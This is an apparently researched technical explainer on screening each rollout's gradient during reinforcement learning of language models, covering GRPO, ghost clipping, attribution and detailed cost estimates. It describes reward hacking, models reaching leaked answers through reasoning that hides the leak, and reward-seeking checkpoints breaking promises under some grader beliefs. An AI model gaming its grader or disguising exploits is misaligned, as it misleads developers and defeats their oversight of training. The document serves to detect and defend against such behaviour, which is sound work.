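# Screening the gradient of every rollout during reinforcement learning of language models: costs, methods and limits

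## What it means to screen each rollout's gradient

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a large language model improves by trial and error. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The optimiser then reinforces the exploit just as it would a genuine solution.

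Every answer contributes its own small change to the weights. Ordinary training adds these changes together and applies only the total. Screening gradients means examining each contribution before it is added and leaving out those that would strengthen unwanted behaviour. This is difficult largely because standard training software never computes the separate contributions.

### One training step

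A rollout is one complete answer or episode that the model generates during training, together with its prompt. A common method for turning rollouts into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of several answers that the model generates to the same question.

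The grader can be another network or a set of rules. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used rules to train their reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a program compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the submitted code against tests. The training program then converts rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is the number that multiplies its gradient:

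$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r* stands for the rewards of all the answers to one question. If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on how the group's standard deviation is computed. Dividing by three instead of four under the square root gives advantages of ±0.87. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group's rewards would not change the weights.

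Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias. In a group of sixteen with a single success, that success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. This matters for a screen because an exploit that produces the group's only success enters the update with nearly four times the weight it would have in an evenly split group.

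Next comes backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. It works backwards through the network and finds how a small change in each weight would alter the objective. For rollout *i*, an answer *o* to question *q*, the result is

$$g_i = \text{advantage}_i \cdot \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the question and the tokens before it, and |*o*| is the number of tokens. This is the per-rollout gradient: up to the step size, the change in the weights that one rollout alone would produce. With a positive advantage it makes the answer more probable, with a negative one less.

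The formula is exact for the first update after the model generates its rollouts, ignoring GRPO's separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model. On later updates from the same rollouts, GRPO also multiplies each term by the ratio of new to old probability, and clips that ratio. Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them over sixteen updates, so the ratio and clipping apply to most of their updates.

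Finally, the optimiser sums the gradients and updates the weights. Each update in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 512 rollouts, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. The run's 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million rollouts in total, and each rollout's gradient has one entry for every weight it affects.

### What the sum hides

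Suppose the four toy answers respond to a math question whose prompt leaks the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, and the model has only two weights. Raising one weight makes the model calculate more, and raising the other makes it copy the problem number more. The gradients below are invented.

| Rollout | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
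| Correct calculation | +1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Copied number, with a plausible derivation added | +1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Calculation with a slip in it | −1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Number copied wrongly | −1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Sum | | | (2, 2) |

The update strengthens calculating and copying equally. A veto sets a flagged rollout's weight in the update to zero. Vetoing the successful copy would leave (2, −1), which strengthens calculating and weakens copying. Nobody could work out the copy's contribution from the total alone, because four harmless rollouts contributing (0.5, 0.5) each would also add up to (2, 2).

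Real training produces only the total, and the reason lies in how a linear layer works. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and layers of this kind hold the vast majority of the weights in a transformer, the network design behind current language models. For one rollout of T tokens, the input is a matrix A with one row per token and d columns. The layer multiplies it by its weight matrix W, which has d rows and p columns, and outputs Y = AW. Backpropagation later delivers a matrix G of the same shape as Y, which holds the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of Y. (The loss is the objective with its sign reversed, so the optimiser moves against its gradient. The advantage is already inside G, because it multiplies the rollout's loss.) A single weight in row *j* and column *k* of W affects the output at every token, so the chain rule adds up one product per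 token:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{tj}\,G_{tk}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = A^{\top}G$$

With B rollouts, the software stacks all the A matrices into one tall matrix, stacks the G matrices likewise, and multiplies the two stacks once. The result is the sum of the B products, but the hardware adds over rollouts and tokens in the same operation, so no individual product exists in memory. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which needed the individual products to choose training data, notes a further obstacle, which is that standard training releases each layer's A and G as soon as it has computed that layer's total.

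Leaving a rollout out is easy once someone has decided to. *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (2023) writes the weighted version of the same multiplication, with one extra factor per example between the stacked A and the stacked G:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} c_i\,A_i^{\top}G_i$$

Setting a factor *c* to zero removes that rollout's contribution and takes almost no computation. Choosing the factors in time takes much more. A score that covers the whole network needs information from every layer, but ordinary backpropagation starts with the last layers and discards the values used to compute their gradients before it reaches the early ones.

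### Why look at gradients as well as text

Many developers read the rollouts or have another model read them. One drawback is that the text can look sound while the update reinforces a shortcut. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested the case of the leaked problem number in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They planted such leaks in a mathematics dataset and showed a model reaching the leaked answer through reasoning that never mentions the leak.

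Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a broader reason for concern. A model that pursues whatever its grader rewards can behave identically to one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about the grader. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the documents described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment compares whole checkpoints,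 so it cannot show which rollouts produced the change, which is what a per-rollout screen is meant to find.

The gradient also carries information that the text lacks. In the toy group, two rollouts copy the problem number, and a reader who objects to copying would flag both. But the failed copy has a negative advantage, so its gradient makes copying less likely, and removing it would do harm. A text monitor that was also given the advantages could avoid this mistake. It would still lack information about how the current model's internal activations enter the update, which the gradient reflects through A and G.

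A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. It can't be interpreted in terms of copying or honesty until someone supplies a target direction, which is a direction in weight space that represents the behaviour. Only experiments can show whether real behaviours have directions as clean as the second coordinate in the toy example.

The measures developers already take against reward hacking are less selective. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks. In the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, they used preference rewards from such models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use may lead to reward hacking. This limits the policy's exposure to those rewards, but it gives up useful rollouts along with harmful ones.

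### Two fields that already needed separate gradients

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has more than a small influence on the trained model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) enforces it at every step by measuring the length of each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed threshold down to that threshold, adding the results together and mixing in random noise. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the plain method, which stores a separate gradient for every example, as impractical for large language models because it uses too much memory. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, wanted the lengths in order to sample examples with large gradients more often. Most software frameworks then offered no way to get gradients for individual examples, and running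 one backward pass per example was very slow because it lost the parallelism that makes batches fast. Later techniques such as ghost clipping find the lengths without forming the gradients. A screen can reuse much of this machinery, but a veto keeps or discards each gradient whole, depending mainly on its direction, where DP-SGD scales it according to its length.

Data attribution supplies the part about direction. It estimates which training examples caused a behaviour of the trained model. One widely used method, TracIn, starts from a function *f* that measures the behaviour, for instance the log-probability of a particular answer. If a training step with step size η moves the weights by η times the sum of the gradients, then to a first approximation

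$$f(\theta_{\text{after}}) - f(\theta_{\text{before}}) \approx \eta \sum_i \nabla f \cdot g_i$$

so each example's share of the change is the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of *f*. If *f* measures copying in the toy group, its gradient is (0, 1), and the four scores are 0, 3, 0 and −1. The successful copy stands out and the failed copy gets credit for working against the habit. The approximation covers one small step under plain gradient descent. It does not cover what the changed model goes on to generate, which in reinforcement learning becomes the next batch of training data.

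Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed that difficulty in *A Snapshot of Influence* by attributing changes only within a single round of data collection and training. Their *f* measured expected return, and in small control and navigation tasks the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantages, such as a positive advantage for a poor action or a negative one for a good action. Filtering out harmful records in every round sped up learning and raised final returns, both in those tasks and in training a language model on human feedback. The method is similar in form to a live gradient filter but has a different purpose. It selects for higher return, so it is not designed to remove a reward hack that increases return.

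### Three uses of the same scores

A live veto has to score every rollout before the optimiser applies the summed gradient. It needs its target directions in advance and slows the training loop. It can also miss a harmful rollout, which then affects the weights, or flag a useful one, which is then lost to training. Some proposed vetoes use only text. The forum post *Consent-Based RL* suggests having a frozen earlier copy of the model read and approve each trajectory before the update. The post reports no experiment, and a commenter objected that the model in training would have an incentive to make its output look good to the judge.

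An audit can instead take place after training. The software keeps a compressed record of each gradient, and investigators compare the records with a behaviour once they have noticed it, so nobody has to guess the behaviour beforehand. *Traceprop* (2026) does this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices. It captures A and G during the normal backward pass, forms each example's gradient for those matrices alone, and stores a short sketch of it. The gradients matched those from separate backward passes, with a cosine similarity of 1.000000 for every example in a test batch. An audit can identify the rollouts behind an unwanted behaviour, but by then the model has already learned it, and the developer has to retrain or return to an earlier checkpoint.

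Data selection for efficiency, which aims to spend computation on the examples that improve the model most, has the most results so far. *LESSER* (2026) uses gradients from the output layer only. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this cut the time for a model with one billion weights from 6.49 hours to 1.65, and across three settings it ran 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than full gradients. *Dr. Post-Training* reports better performance than standard training in supervised fine-tuning and in two forms of reinforcement learning. These results show that per-example scores are practical to compute and useful at moderate scale, but they are weaker evidence that such scores can be used to veto rollouts. Data selection succeeds if the chosen examples are better on average, even if it misjudges many of them, whereas a safety screen may have to catch one rollout in thousands.

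A brief web search in December 2026 found no laboratory that reports screening per-rollout gradients in production. This is only weak evidence that none does, since companies need not publish how they train their models. The closest practice it found is at Anthropic. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. That monitor uses activations, the intermediate values inside the network, rather than gradients. It was applied to a sample of episodes to measure how often the awareness occurs, with no mention of removing the flagged episodes from training.

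## Estimating the cost of one screened training step

Screening a training step uses arithmetic, GPU memory, network traffic, storage and waiting time, and a method that reduces one of these can increase another. The table estimates the resources needed for the simplest possible screen, which runs a separate forward and backward pass on every rollout, takes the inner product of the gradient with one target direction, records that score and discards the gradient. N is the number of parameters in the model, B the number of rollouts in the step and T the number of tokens in each rollout. The example assumes 8 billion parameters and 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens. Its figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

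| Resource | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6NTB for the passes, 2NB for the inner products | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ and 8.2 × 10¹² operations |
| GPU memory | 2N bytes for the current gradient, 2N for the target, plus one rollout's activations | 32 GB plus activations |
| Network traffic | 4B bytes of scores, plus any weights that GPUs fetch again for the extra passes | 2 KB plus weights |
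| Storage | 4B bytes of scores (2NB bytes if the screen keeps every gradient) | 2 KB (8.2 TB) |
| Waiting time | Added training time, less whatever overlaps with other work | Depends on the schedule |

### Storage, memory and traffic

At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so a step with 512 rollouts produces about 8 TB of gradients. For a trillion-parameter model, one rollout's gradient takes 2 TB and 512 take about a petabyte. Batches can also be much larger. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 rollouts per step as typical for a 32-billion-parameter model in production. That is roughly 512 TB of gradients per step. Four-byte precision doubles all of these figures.

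Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs with 186 GB of memory each. That is just under 6 TB in total, so the GPUs could not hold 512 gradients even if they stored nothing else. Their training step lasted 185 seconds, and writing the gradients to disk in that time would require a sustained write speed of 44 GB per second.

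Smaller records avoid the problem. One 4-byte number per rollout takes 2 KB for a step of 512 rollouts. A sketch of 65,536 such numbers takes about 262 KB per rollout, or 134 MB for the step, regardless of the model's size.

GPU memory can run out well before storage does. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) give the memory needed to hold every example's gradient at once as proportional to the product of the batch size, the number of layers and the size of each layer's weight matrix. Processing one layer at a time removes the factor for the number of layers, but a square layer of width 4,096 still needs 34 MB per rollout, or 17 GB for 512 rollouts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) needed a separate gradient of the reward model for every answer to measure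 how easily a small change to that model could flip the sign of the answer's advantage. They quickly ran out of memory, even with fairly small reward models, and limited the calculation to the final linear layer. The same memory calculation applies to gradients of the model being trained.

Activations take up memory too. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts roughly 20 intermediate values per token, per layer and per unit of width, at 2 bytes each. For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, a single rollout of 4,000 tokens produces about 21 GB of activations, more than the 16 GB its gradient takes up. Training software usually saves only a fraction of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which reduces memory use but adds computation.

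Network traffic is the easiest part of the estimate to keep small. In ordinary training, GPUs that process different rollouts exchange summed gradients. Sending all 512 gradients separately would move 8 TB, but computing the scores doesn't require this. If a model is split across several GPUs, each can multiply its slice of the gradient by its slice of the target, and the GPUs then add up their partial results for each rollout. Traffic from the extra passes is harder to limit, because GPUs that share a model may have to send each other its weights again on each pass.

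### Arithmetic

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4, because each linear layer needs two matrix products of the same size as the forward one. The first, AᵀG, gives the gradient of the layer's weights. The second multiplies G by the transpose of the weight matrix and passes the result back to the previous layer. Forming weight gradients therefore accounts for half of the backward pass and a third of all training arithmetic.

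Only that third is affected by whether the software forms one summed gradient or 512 separate ones, and both take the same number of operations. For a layer with a d-by-p weight matrix, the stacked product over the whole batch takes 2BTdp operations. The B separate products take 2Tdp each, which gives the same total. However, the output grows from one d-by-p matrix to B of them.

The count needs two corrections. First, it leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. How To Scale Your Model puts this part at T/(8D) of the rest of the arithmetic, for a rollout of T tokens and a model of width D. At width 4,096, it adds about 12% for a rollout of 4,000 tokens and doubles the total for one of 32,768. Second, mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many blocks, so their arithmetic depends on the parameters that each token uses, but a full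 gradient needs space for all the parameters. For these models, storage is therefore an even larger problem relative to arithmetic than the table suggests.

### One backward pass per rollout

The naive method computes each rollout's gradient separately, without combining the rollouts. A developer can set it up in two ways, which require very different amounts of computing resources.

The two-pass version runs a forward and backward pass on each rollout, scores the rollout and discards the gradient. It then trains as usual on the rollouts that pass the screen. The screen repeats the work of training, so it doubles the arithmetic if training goes through the batch once.

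The one-pass version computes each rollout's gradient once, scores it, and adds it to a running total if it passes. The only extra arithmetic is the inner product, which takes 2N operations, compared with 6NT for the forward and backward passes. For a 4,000-token rollout, that is one part in 12,000. This version needs a second gradient-sized buffer. It also needs a threshold fixed in advance, because the software accepts or rejects each rollout before scoring the next.

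Any remaining overhead comes from lost GPU efficiency. A GPU runs at full speed only if it does enough arithmetic, typically a few hundred operations, for each byte it moves to or from memory. For a square layer of width 4,096, computing the weight gradient of a 100-token answer takes about 95 operations per byte, so the GPU spends most of its time moving data. A 4,000-token answer takes about 1,350 operations per byte and can keep the GPU busy on its own. Goodfellow's objection that separate passes lose the parallelism of a batch therefore applies fully to short answers but much less to long reasoning.

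Some training runs already process one rollout per pass because they use a microbatch size of one and no packing. *MOLT* (2026), which introduces a framework for reinforcement learning of agents, compares throughput on a 30-billion-parameter model with these settings. Running a separate pass for each rollout would add no computation to such a run. The screen would still have to check each gradient before the software adds it to the running total or merges it with gradients from other GPUs.

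Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, timed the two-pass version during reinforcement learning. Their method computes a reference gradient from preferred solutions to a set of validation problems. It then runs a backward pass on each rollout and scores the rollout by the inner product of its gradient with the reference. It drops rollouts with negative scores and weights the others by their scores. Scoring took 0.12 seconds per rollout on average, or about 61 seconds for a step with 512 rollouts. The paper reports this timing alongside cost plots for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on two A100 GPUs. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model on the same two GPUs would need about a second per rollout and eight minutes per step.

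Even so, their total training time was shorter than with ordinary PPO, because dropped rollouts need no training. They trained on each surviving rollout twice, so one scoring pass adds about half as much arithmetic as training on the full batch, and dropping half the rollouts saves as much arithmetic as scoring adds. On grade-school mathematics, negative scores began to outnumber positive ones between steps 200 and 300 of a 382-step run. A safety screen that dropped only one rollout in a thousand would save almost no training, so scoring would add almost its full amount of arithmetic to every step.

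### How much of a step is training

Training is only one phase of a step, so a screen that doubles training time does not double the step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the duration of a synchronous step, in which each phase starts when the previous one ends, as

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{rollout}} + T_{\text{reward}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{sync}}$$

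where the last term is the time to copy the new weights to the GPUs that generate rollouts. If the screen makes the update phase longer by a fraction *x*, the step grows by *x* times that phase's share of the total.

Generation usually takes the largest share of the time in a training step, and that share depends on answer length. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model with answer lengths taken from production traffic, and 58% after they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *DORA* (2026) reports 50% to 80%. In the runs that *History Rhymes* (2025) analyses, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could reach 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

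Generation takes longer than training, even though training does about three times as much arithmetic per token, because a model generates its answer one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each token. Training processes all the tokens of a finished answer together. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) reports that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same batch size and length limit, generation took 320 seconds and a forward and backward pass took 36 seconds.

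Scoring normally takes a small share of the step. It took 7% in a task from *RollPacker* (2025) where another language model judged the answers. But scoring can also take longer than generation or the update. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a language model graded each answer against several criteria, and scoring took 60 seconds per step, compared with 40 for generation and 15 for the update. *Neos* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model that learned to search and reason about images, is an extreme case in which rollouts took most of the time. They took 80 to 90 minutes per update, including waits for tools, while optimisation took about 6 minutes.

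The table shows what a screen would add to five of these runs. A screen might add 5% if it computed its scores from the A and G matrices of the ordinary backward pass. A 50% rise corresponds to the early steps of the method Shu and colleagues tested, and a 100% rise to a complete second pass.

| Run | Generation | Training | Step longer if training rises 5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
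| Iso and colleagues, reasoning model | 72% | 17% | 0.8% | 8% | 17% |
| Iso and colleagues, base model | 66% | 21% | 1.0% | 10% | 21% |
| *RollPacker*, model as judge | 71% | 22% | 1.1% | 11% | 22% |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | 35% | 13% | 0.7% | 7% | 13% |
| *Neos* | 93% | 7% | 0.3% | 3% | 7% |

In synchronous training, even the two-pass naive method may lengthen a step by a fifth or less if it runs about as efficiently as ordinary training and has enough memory. This percentage increase will grow as generation gets faster. Iso and colleagues sped up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The reasoning model's step fell from 185 to 137 seconds while training stayed at about 31 seconds, so a second pass would add 22% instead of 17%.

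A synchronous step also contains idle time that a screen might use. In one step that *History Rhymes* examines, the first GPU to finish its rollouts sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase, until the longest answer was finished. The weights do not change during that phase, so a gradient computed then would be exact for the first update. The rewards may not be available yet, but the advantage only multiplies the gradient, so the screen could apply it to the score afterwards. The obstacle is that the GPU would need enough memory for activations and a gradient alongside the generation software.

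### When generation and training overlap

Many newer systems no longer alternate between the phases. In the fully asynchronous mode that *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes, one pool of GPUs generates rollouts continuously and a separate pool trains on whichever have finished. A rough model of the time between updates is then

$$T_{\text{step}} \approx \max(T_{\text{rollout}},\; T_{\text{update}})$$

and the effect of a screen depends on which pool is slower.

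If generation is slower than training, the training GPUs have spare time. *PEARL* (2026) reports a software-engineering task in which rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even with four times as many GPUs as training. If the two phases overlapped perfectly at those speeds, training could take more than four times as long before it delayed the run. Reported times can also suggest more spare time than there is. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run as limited by generation, with 763 seconds to generate a minibatch and 288 to train on it. But three nodes were generating. If each produced its own minibatches and paused 74 seconds to load new weights each time, a minibatch would arrive about every 280 seconds, and the trainer would have almost no spare time.

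If training and generation run at the same time and training is slower, the screen adds its full running time to the step. Iso and colleagues also ran their reasoning model asynchronously, with 12 nodes for generation and 4 for training. Each step took 75.0 seconds, including 10.4 seconds in which the trainer waited for rollouts. Speculative decoding cut the step to 60.5 seconds and the wait to 0.6 seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent on training and recomputing token probabilities. If those two tasks split the time as they did in the synchronous run, training took about 38 seconds. Doubling that with a second pass for the screen would lengthen the step by more than 60%, compared with about 20% in the synchronous run.

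Spare time on the training GPUs is still usable capacity, since an operator could move some of those GPUs to generation. In a well-balanced system, it is more useful to count the extra hardware needed to keep up the same pace. If 4 of 16 nodes are used for training, doubling the trainer's work would take four more nodes, or 25% more hardware. A 50% increase in work would take two more nodes, and a 5% increase would take a fifth of a node.

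Asynchronous training also limits how early a screen can run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the sampled tokens were on average five model versions behind the trainer. A score computed with the weights that generated a rollout would therefore be based on an outdated gradient, so an exact screen has to wait until the trainer is about to use the rollout.

### Four levels of output

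The output that requires the fewest resources is the norm, or length, of each rollout's gradient. It is one number per rollout and needs no target direction. It shows which rollouts would move the weights furthest, but not in which direction. In the earlier toy group, the correct calculation and the successful copy both have gradients of length 3, so the norm doesn't distinguish them.

The inner product of a rollout's gradient with the copying direction separates rollouts that copy from those that don't. For each target, the developer must compute one number per rollout and store a vector as large as the model's gradient, which takes 16 GB for 8 billion parameters. The developer may also have to recompute that vector as the weights change. Shu and colleagues computed their vector from the current model.

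A sketch of the gradient allows approximate comparisons with targets chosen later, and the full gradient allows exact ones. The last column of the table uses the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, which had 5.3 million rollouts, as an example of a long training run.

| Output | Per rollout | 512 rollouts, 8 billion parameters | 512 rollouts, 1 trillion parameters | 5.3 million rollouts, 8 billion parameters |
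|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 4 bytes | 2 KB | 2 KB | 21 MB |
| Inner product with one target | 4 bytes | 2 KB, plus 16 GB for the target | 2 KB, plus 2 TB for the target | 21 MB, plus targets |
| Sketch of 65,536 numbers | 262 KB | 134 MB | 134 MB | 1.4 TB |
| Full gradient | 2 bytes per parameter | 8.2 TB | 1 PB | 85 PB |

A method can require a lot of computation even when its output is small. The naive method forms the whole gradient even when it outputs only a norm. Sketches can require even more computation. Multiplying an 8-billion-entry gradient by a dense random matrix to get 65,536 numbers takes about five times as much arithmetic as the forward and backward pass on a 4,000-token rollout, which is why practical sketches use sparse or structured projections.

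Full gradients are also the only output that a developer can recreate on demand. A developer who saves the text and advantage of every rollout, and the weights at each step, can rerun the backward pass for any rollout that later looks suspicious. For 10,400 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights take up about 166 TB, roughly 1/500 of the space the gradients would fill.

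## Computing norms and similarities without forming the gradients

The naive screen builds a 16 GB gradient for each rollout of an 8-billion-parameter model and keeps only one number from it. DP-SGD needs only the length of each gradient, and engineers working on it found how to compute that length from the A and G matrices of an ordinary backward pass. With small changes, their methods can also compare each rollout's gradient with a target direction and exclude the rollouts that fail the test.

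### From clipping to an exact veto

Shrinking an example's gradient by some factor has the same effect as multiplying its loss by that factor before differentiating. Lee and Kifer (2020), in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, built their method on this fact. Fast gradient clipping works as follows:

1. Run the batch forward and compute each example's loss.
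2. Run a backward pass. At each layer, use A and G to form every example's gradient for that layer, record its squared norm and discard it.
3. Add up each example's squared norms over all layers and take the square root.
4. Set the example's factor to 1 if this norm is below the clipping threshold, and otherwise to the threshold divided by the norm.
5. Multiply each loss by its factor, add up the results and run a second backward pass on the total.

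The method computes the sum of the clipped gradients exactly. With batches of 128 examples, it ran 54 to 94 times faster than a loop over single examples, depending on the model. The speed-up would be far smaller for long rollouts, because much of it comes from processing examples in batches instead of one at a time.

A veto changes only the factors. If *s* is a rollout's score and τ the highest score that the developer will accept, then

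$$c_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{if } s_i > \tau\end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\theta \sum_i c_i L_i = \sum_{i:\,s_i\le\tau} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

Because differentiation is linear, the second backward pass returns the sum of the accepted rollouts' gradients. Factors of 0 and 1 have a precedent in differentially private training. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a clipping rule that keeps a gradient unchanged if its norm is within the threshold and drops it otherwise. A screen for behaviour would use a similarity score instead of the norm.

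Some details of the training loss can make this inexact. The software has to treat the factors as constants when it differentiates the loss. If it divides the loss by the number of tokens in the batch, it has to fix that number before the veto, or the accepted rollouts' gradients will grow. Rollouts also must not affect one another's losses, as they can in mixture-of-experts models that add a load-balancing term computed over the whole batch. A vetoed rollout still influences the others in its group through the average reward, unless the developer recomputes their advantages.

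### Lengths from two small matrices

Fast gradient clipping still forms each example's gradient one layer at a time, which takes a lot of memory in large layers. For the embedding layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the gradients of ten examples take up about 1.5 GB. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) avoided forming these gradients for linear and embedding layers, so they called their method ghost clipping.

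To see why it works, write *a* and *g* with a subscript for the rows of A and G that belong to one token. The rollout's gradient for the layer is a sum with one term per token, each the product of a column *a* and a row *g*. The squared length of a sum equals the sum of the inner products between all pairs of its terms, and for terms of this form each inner product splits into two short ones:

$$\lVert A^\top G\rVert^2 = \sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_s\cdot a_t)\,(g_s\cdot g_t)$$

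The first factors are the entries of AAᵀ and the second are the entries of GGᵀ. Both matrices are T × T, whatever the size of the layer. The software multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products.

A layer with two inputs, two outputs and two tokens is small enough to check by hand:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The direct route forms the gradient and squares its entries:

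$$A^\top G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 2^2+1^2+0^2+1^2=6$$

The ghost route gives the same number:

$$AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad GG^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 1\cdot4+1\cdot0+1\cdot0+2\cdot1=6$$

Goodfellow's 2015 method is the special case of a single token, where the length of the gradient is the product of the lengths of *a* and *g*.

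Li and colleagues compared ghost clipping with Opacus, a software library that stores every example's gradient. Ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus, and almost as little as ordinary training. On a 24 GB GPU, Opacus could not process even one example with GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. Ghost clipping could, and it processed about 10% more examples per second than fast gradient clipping.

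### Choosing a route for each layer

The two T-by-T matrices hold 2T² numbers per rollout and the layer's gradient holds dp, so the ghost route needs less memory only if 2T² is smaller than dp. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) turned this into a rule for software to apply to each layer separately, using the ghost norm if the inequality holds and forming the gradient otherwise.

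The rule matters most for image models, where T is the number of positions in an image and shrinks from layer to layer. For one image in an 18-layer network, Bu and colleagues calculate that using ghost norms in every layer requires storing 399 million numbers, forming gradients in every layer requires 11.5 million, and choosing the method that needs less storage in each layer requires 1.0 million.

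In a language model, T is the same for every layer, but the layers differ in size. For a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B and a rollout of 4,000 tokens, 2T² is 32 million. The rule then calls for forming the gradients of the attention layers, which have 4 to 17 million weights each, and using ghost norms for the 59-million-weight layers of the feed-forward blocks and the still larger output layer.

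### Dropping the second backward pass

Ghost clipping needs two backward passes because the first discards each layer's G before the factors can be computed. Book-keeping, which Bu and colleagues introduced, stores these matrices instead. Its single backward pass computes G for every layer but skips the summed weight gradient, which depends on the factors. When the pass reaches the first layer, every rollout has its score. The software then sets the factors and uses them with the stored A and G matrices to compute each layer's weighted sum. With factors of 0 and 1, the method can veto rollouts in one backward pass.

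On GPT-2 large with short texts of about 100 tokens, book-keeping ran at 83% of the speed of ordinary training and 1.36 times the speed of ghost clipping. Based on operation counts alone, it should have reached 97% of the speed of ordinary training. Bu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the mechanism for accessing A and G in PyTorch, the standard training library.

Those texts are far shorter than reasoning rollouts, and the stored matrices need more memory as length grows. A model with Llama 3 8B's dimensions produces about 43,000 layer outputs per token in each of its 32 blocks. By calculation, storing G for all of them takes 2.8 MB per token, or 11 GB for a rollout of 4,000 tokens. Beyond about 5,100 tokens, the stored G matrices take more memory than the rollout's gradient for the same layers.

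Book-keeping also requires keeping every A until the end of the pass, which conflicts with the usual practice of discarding activations and recomputing them. No GPU could hold these matrices for a whole batch of long rollouts, so the software would have to screen each microbatch separately, against a threshold fixed in advance. A developer who wants to reject the highest-scoring 1% of the batch, for example, still needs the second pass.

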